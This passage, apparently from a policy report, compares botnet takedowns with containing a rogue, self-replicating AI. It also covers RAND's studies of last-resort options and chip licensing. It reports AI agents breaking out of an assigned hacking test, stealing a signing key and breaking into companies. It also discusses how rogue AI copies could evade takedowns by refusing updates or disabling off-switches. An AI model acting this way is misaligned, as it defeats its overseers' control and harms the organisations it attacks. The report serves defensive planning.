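Conficker's author responded quickly. On 16 February, researchers identified a version that could update without using the web addresses. Another version followed within weeks, and from 1 April it would generate 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 domain endings, most of them run by individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to ask registries around the world for help, and nearly all of them agreed. One address on Conficker's list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to keep millions of infected machines from overloading its website.

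The blocking mostly worked, but the group missed two addresses in March, and nearly a million machines received the new version. These machines could pass updates directly to one another, and in April the malware's author used that route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. The Rendon Group's report calls the blocking "very successful", but it relies on interviews with 15 members of the group that did the blocking, and the description fits the older versions better than the newest one.

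Members of the group called the clean-up their biggest failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole records to measure the clean-up in 62 countries. Six years after the worm appeared, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the attackers had abandoned them long before. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

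Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries, but they could have missed a small effect because there were only a handful of them. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and that other customers' machines were reinfected soon after the worm was removed.

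### GameOver Zeus

The GameOver Zeus botnet stole banking passwords. According to *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (2014), an FBI agent's statement to a US court, it appeared in September 2011 and infected between 500,000 and a million computers, of which about 250,000 were active at any time. Peterson put US losses at over $100 million, including a single theft of $6.9 million.

Earlier versions of Zeus took orders from central servers, which defenders had learned to track and block. *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here* (Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, 2013) reports that the criminals switched to a peer-to-peer design, apparently for that reason. Each infected machine kept a list of others, its peers, and got updates from them. A few thousand machines also worked as relays, passing orders out from the criminals and stolen data back to them. If a machine lost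 touch with its peers, it fell back on a list of 1,000 web addresses that changed every week. Seizing one server or blocking one address would have had almost no effect on the botnet.

Investigators had to take over all three channels together, and *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) describes how they did it. They replaced the machines' lists of peers with the addresses of sinkholes, and did much the same with the lists of relays. They needed help from internet providers with the relays, because machines changed relay only when the current one stopped responding. Registries then pointed the backup addresses at the investigators' server. Some registries volunteered, while others wanted a court order.

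A court issued the order against the Gameover Zeus botnet on 28 May 2014, about two years and eight months after the botnet appeared. The US government had applied for it in secret, under laws that allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception of communications. Peterson explained that the operators could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours and had done so many times after researchers interfered with it or published its weaknesses. Police from 11 other countries took part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*.

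About six weeks later, the government told the court that all or nearly all of the active machines were communicating only with its substitute server. But the number of infected machines had fallen by just 31%, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*.

The takedown also left the people behind the botnet in place. US prosecutors charged its alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, who lived in Russia, but nobody appeared in court on his behalf. On 10 July criminals began emailing out a new version. It had no peer-to-peer network, and the old network stayed under defenders' control, according to Sophos' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability*, so the criminals had to start infecting machines again. Researchers who had worked on the takedown told Krebs on Security (2014) they were surprised that the operators hadn't fought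 back in the weeks before the new version appeared. The takedown is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works against an operator who fights back.

### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 and grew into a service that criminals used to install other malware on people's computers. Police took control of it in January 2021 after a two-year investigation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). The operation covered the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) names Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, as the coordinators. Investigators used ordinary powers of criminal investigation to seize several hundred servers and redirect the infected machines to servers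 run by the police.

Holding the servers also allowed police to clean machines remotely. Emotet's bots installed whatever updates the command servers sent, so German federal police prepared an update that cut each machine's contact with the criminals and used a timer to remove Emotet on 25 April 2021. This reached far more machines than letters from internet providers could have. But the update left behind any other malicious programs that Emotet had installed.

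Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. Its operators rebuilt the network by using another botnet, TrickBot, to install a new version of Emotet on machines TrickBot already controlled. Security experts had predicted something like this in January, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*. Police had identified two suspects in Ukraine, but enough of the people and software remained to rebuild the network.

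| | Conficker | GameOver Zeus | Emotet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting to takedown | 83 days | About 2 years and 8 months | Over 6 years |
| Countries involved | Over 100, mostly through their registries | 12 | 8 |
| Legal power | None, only voluntary cooperation | US court orders | Criminal investigations in each country |
| Clean-up | Nearly a million machines still infected after six years | Infections down 31% after about six weeks | Police file removed Emotet but not other malware |
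| What survived | A newer version that could still update | The alleged leader, and a new version within about six weeks | Operators who rebuilt the network within ten months |

### Why cleaning machines takes so much longer

Defenders need the help of fairly few organisations to cut off a botnet. Three companies managed all five address endings that the first version of Conficker used. Cleaning the infected machines, however, requires reaching each owner. Sinkhole data in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) show GameOver Zeus on an average of 95,000 internet addresses a day, across about 212 countries and territories. Many owners did not know their machines were infected, because a well-made bot barely slows a computer down.

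Cutting off the operator also makes cleaning seem less urgent. An internet provider has to pay staff to help customers remove a program that no longer does anything, and Asghari and colleagues suspect that some providers chose not to. That was probably a mistake, because about 15% of the addresses with GameOver Zeus also had Conficker, which suggests that a machine with one neglected infection is likely to pick up others.

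The law is a further obstacle. The *Second Amended Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2014) let the government run substitute servers and record which machines contacted them, but barred it from collecting the content of communications. It didn't authorise anyone to delete software from victims' computers. The German file for Emotet deleted software from the machines of people who hadn't agreed to it and might have blamed the police if something had broken.

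Defenders have to keep blocking a botnet's operators for as long as infected machines remain. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the backup addresses of the Srizbi spam botnet, but FireEye ran short of money after about two weeks and the operators regained control. The group working against Conficker was still registering addresses months ahead in 2010, though by then some countries' registries had said they would stop helping. A study reviewed in *Marked for Disruption* (2021) found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, so the three cases here may be more successful than average.

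### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI copies would be easier to find and remove than bots in some ways. A large model needs scarce hardware, so its copies would probably run on hundreds or thousands of servers rather than millions of home computers. The servers' owners would mostly be companies that pay for the electricity and want their chips back. If 300 copies were running at 15 cloud providers, defenders would have to persuade 15 companies, a much smaller job than the Conficker group faced. Each copy would also be easier to notice than a bot because it would use far more power and memory.

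Cutting off orders, the part of a takedown that usually works, would achieve much less against a rogue AI. A bot mostly sits idle without an operator, but an AI copy that has its own weights can make its own plans and needs no command server. Six weeks into the GameOver Zeus takedown, 69% of the infected machines still had the software, but it was nearly harmless. If each of those machines had been running its own AI copy, those copies would still have been working.

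Defenders would therefore depend on cleaning, which has been very slow. GameOver Zeus infections fell by about 0.9% a day in those six weeks, and Conficker infections by about 0.13% a day in the median country. To hold back AI copies that double every three days, defenders would have to remove 21% a day, more than twenty times the GameOver Zeus rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because few people hurry to remove a program that has stopped doing harm, and the owner of an expensive server would presumably act faster.

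Blocking communication could still weaken a group of copies, since they couldn't easily share stolen credentials or divide up work. It would do more against a worm like Guan and colleagues', because the worm's machines without a GPU depend on a shared model much as bots depend on a command server. But agents may find new ways to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did after losing their first message board.

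AI copies could also respond to a takedown faster than a criminal could. Conficker's next version appeared four days after defenders announced their plans, and GameOver Zeus's operators did nothing visible for weeks. A copy that noticed others disappearing could start moving within minutes, without waiting for a person to write new code. Secrecy, which defenders used against GameOver Zeus, would therefore matter even more, but it is hard to keep with many partners. The Conficker group's mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it.

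The Emotet method is the least likely to work against a rogue AI. It worked because the bots accepted any update from their command servers. An AI copy might accept no updates, or might inspect the file and refuse to install it.

Identifying suspects didn't stop GameOver Zeus or Emotet from returning, so a rogue AI's lack of a human operator to arrest is less of a disadvantage than it sounds. A bigger worry is a capable model small enough to run on household devices, because the owners would be as hard to reach as Conficker's victims.

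## Last resorts: disabling chips, cutting the internet, electromagnetic pulse

If a rogue AI had spread to machines all over the world, getting all their owners to remove it might take too long. A government might then consider measures that don't depend on reaching each owner. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, examines three: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI used against the rogue one.

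The paper assumes an extreme case in which the AI is on computers worldwide, or soon will be, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. Vermeer chose options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centres, although that is one of the more promising ways to stop a large model, because it needs scarce hardware to run.

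### A nuclear pulse from high altitude

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden voltages in wires and other conductors below. Vermeer concentrates on the first and fastest part of the pulse because it does the most damage to electronics. At its peak, the electric field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. The voltage in a short conductor is roughly:

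voltage = field strength × length

A one-centimetre antenna would therefore pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. Equipment on long cables is even more vulnerable, and a slower part of the pulse can wreck the power grid.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, so the same antenna inside would pick up only 50 volts. Vermeer expects large computing facilities, which would be the main targets, to be especially well shielded by their materials and design. Nobody can find out how much damage a real attack would do without carrying one out.

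The pulse is also strong over a smaller area than its reputation suggests. One detonation can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, and a bigger weapon barely helps. Vermeer calculates what it would take to cover a tenth of the Earth's land:

150 million km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

The detonations would have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the next pulse, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be. An AI that survived the early detonations could use the gaps to move.

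Some copies of the AI would probably survive an electromagnetic pulse. An unplugged drive has no long cable to pick up the pulse, so weights stored on one in a metal cabinet might still be readable afterwards. People could also lose the electricity and communications they needed to find the remaining copies. The pulse would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might respond with a strike of their own.

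Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option, because the necessary conditions are extremely unlikely to all hold. If authorities know where the AI is running, they can cut the power there with far less damage. Otherwise, they would have to cover so much of the world that the number of weapons needed would become a problem. It is hard to think of a case in between where a pulse is the best choice.

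### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. The internet has no central off switch, so Vermeer considers several ways to disrupt it.

One way to cut the internet is to interfere with routing. The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks are probably based outside the United States, nobody publishes a full list of them, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse such a large change.

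Governments could also target the Domain Name System, the directory that converts web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this directory. Nine are based in the United States, and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This looks like the most practical shutdown to order. However, many other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would take about a day to fail. An AI could also save the numbers in advance and carry on without the directory, which most people could not do.

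Disconnecting the cables would be more thorough. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks, and companies have laid or planned over 600 undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some. Disconnecting every exchange would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. The Conficker group needed weeks to get registries to block web addresses that hardly anyone was using, so agreement to disconnect whole countries would surely take longer.

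An internet shutdown would stop models that are split between distant machines, and infected devices that rely on a model elsewhere. But, as with any network block, copies with their own weights would keep running, and those in the same data centre could still work together. They could also keep doing harm locally, for example by controlling a factory on the same network.

Shutting down the internet would immediately harm everyone else. Vermeer notes that finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the industrial systems that run critical infrastructure all depend on it. Cloud companies might also lose the remote connections they use to turn machines off. Vermeer thinks a shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to eradicate it without the internet to organise the work.

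### Sending AI against AI

The third option is to release specialised AI tools that have little or no independence. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and, much like cryptocurrency-mining malware, use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Their calculations would have no other purpose. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it.

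Both would need to break into machines that the rogue AI already controls. Vermeer assumes that if a rogue AI can hack this well, its opponents can build tools that can too. The AI Security Institute's December hacking tests make that assumption more plausible, but the tested models faced no active defender. A rogue AI could fix the flaws in its machines to keep other programs out.

Digital vermin would also slow down the machines for their owners, and someone would have to remove the vermin afterwards. A built-in off switch would make that easier, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Even if the vermin succeeded in depriving a rogue copy of processing power, the copy would still be on the machine after the vermin were removed.

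A hunter/killer AI could eradicate the rogue AI, but people would have to keep control of it. Vermeer suspects that keeping control may be impossible, because the hunter/killer might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win. OpenAI's agents set a discouraging precedent when they broke out of a hacking test they had been assigned.

The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its makers could run it on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever hardware it could find. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control, if more computing power does make an AI more capable. That hope seems reasonable as long as most of the world's accelerators remain under friendly control.

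Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. They could be used first, since they need the internet to reach infected machines, followed by an internet shutdown and then the pulse as the final resort. Vermeer doubts that even this combination would be enough, and recommends that governments plan with other countries before a crisis. With agreements already in place, they could use local measures that one country can't carry out alone, such as cutting power to data centres in several countries at once.

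### An exercise in which nobody knew who was attacking

All these measures depend on a government knowing that it is fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which the players did not know this at first. RAND ran the exercise four times from spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, including several who had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials.

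The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half of the two-hour session, they learned that a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

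The players' choices in the first half depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would want to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess would have made it much harder to respond correctly.

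Players therefore looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down only the systems most at risk, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could do it. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, they discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

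A role-play like this can show which facts people ask for and where their plans conflict, but it can't test whether a plan would work on a real network or predict what a real president would do. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so it isn't surprising that the players found it important. The conflict between their preferred responses is a more useful finding, because RAND didn't tell them how to treat each suspect.

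RAND allowed a week for identifying the attacker, which turned out to be realistic. Hugging Face took just as long to learn whose agents had attacked it after cutting them off, and OpenAI cooperated once it knew. A company or government that denied involvement could delay identification for much longer.

Developers usually have several days to report an incident, counted from when they learn of it. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a first report within two days if a model contributes to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. OpenAI's staff found an administrator-level break-in on 5 July.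 If it had been reportable, the European deadline would have been 10 July, a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Californian deadline would have been 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut them off. Neither deadline would have helped with Claude's break-ins, because Anthropic didn't notice them for about three months.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

AI chips could be built to stop working unless someone keeps authorising them. Disabling them this way would be much less destructive than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes such a design. It is mainly meant to stop smugglers and others from using chips in breach of US export controls, but the same mechanism could disable chips that a rogue AI is using.

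Each chip would contain a security module, a protected circuit that can block the rest of the chip. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a digital licence for that chip and signs it with a secret key. The module lets the chip run only if the licence is genuine and current and the chip's built-in software is up to date. When the licence expires, the module blocks the chip until a new licence arrives.

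The issuer shuts a chip down by refusing to renew its licence. This requires no command, so agents can't keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the network. They would have to get a valid licence or defeat the module.

The length of a chip's licence determines how soon it stops. With 30-day licences, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the decision to refuse renewal. If copies of the AI double every three days and can still find new hardware, there would be 32 times as many by then. Daily licences would reduce the average wait to half a day, but every licensed chip would stop if the issuer's own systems failed for more than a day. An internet shutdown would also stop all the chips if they renewed their licences online, including those the defenders use.

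Responders would also need to know which chips to refuse a licence. A licence authorises a chip to run but doesn't control what it runs, so a rogue copy on a legitimate company's server would be using a licensed chip. Without the chip's serial number, the issuer would have to cut off a whole data centre or cloud company. Inside a lab, staff have quicker ways to stop a job, so licences would be most useful when a copy is running on hardware whose owner can't be found or won't help.

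#### What stands in the way

Existing chips have some of the necessary parts, but not the whole design. In 2024 CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to complete it, mostly to make the chips resistant to tampering. An early version could reach some chips sooner through a software update. Even after licensed chips went on sale, older ones would remain in use for years. If a million older chips were still running and each copy of the AI needed eight, they could run 125,000 copies. CNAS also proposes licences mainly for data-centre chips, so the licences would do little about small models on household devices.

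Licences are useless if the owner can remove or fool the module. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that the chips may have to withstand physical attacks by governments. CNAS suggests starting with chips that visibly show tampering, so that inspectors can check them, and making later ones tamper-proof. A rogue AI may be easier to defend against than a government, because an AI on a rented server can attack the module's software but can't open the chip unless it persuades or pays a person to do so.

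The issuer would become an obvious target. Anyone who stole its signing key could make licences for every chip, and anyone who took over its systems could refuse licences to everyone else. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale with the package store's signing key. Requiring several organisations to sign each licence would help, because an attacker would need several keys. But more organisations would have to be working for anyone's chips to run, unless the design allowed a few of them to be missing.

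#### The technology and the law in 2026

Licensed chips were still a proposal in September 2026, when Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* surveyed the available methods. Some products are already called "kill switches" but do less. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, for instance, can halt an agent or a whole company account and block the credentials the agent needs. That could stop an agent that works through the company's systems, but not a stolen model running on someone else's chips.

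US lawmakers have concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check where advanced chips are, using methods such as inspections or location signals. To locate a chip by signal, a server at a known place could send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

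The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

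*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the bill was expected to become part of the annual US defence bill. In mid-November lawmakers were still negotiating, and a final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to bring in the requirement. Rehman has no legal training but makes a sensible objection to the call for "periodic" inspections. If owners can predict a visit, they have time to move the chips. Inspectors looking for tampered licence modules would face the same problem.

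Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act won't create a licence system. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill against Nvidia's objection to "kill switches" by claiming that it forbids them. But the clause it quotes, from an earlier version, only says that the bill doesn't require mechanisms that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Chipmakers could still build kill switches voluntarily, but Nvidia's public opposition makes that unlikely for now. The bill's March text also covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it wouldn't apply to a rogue deployment in an American data centre.
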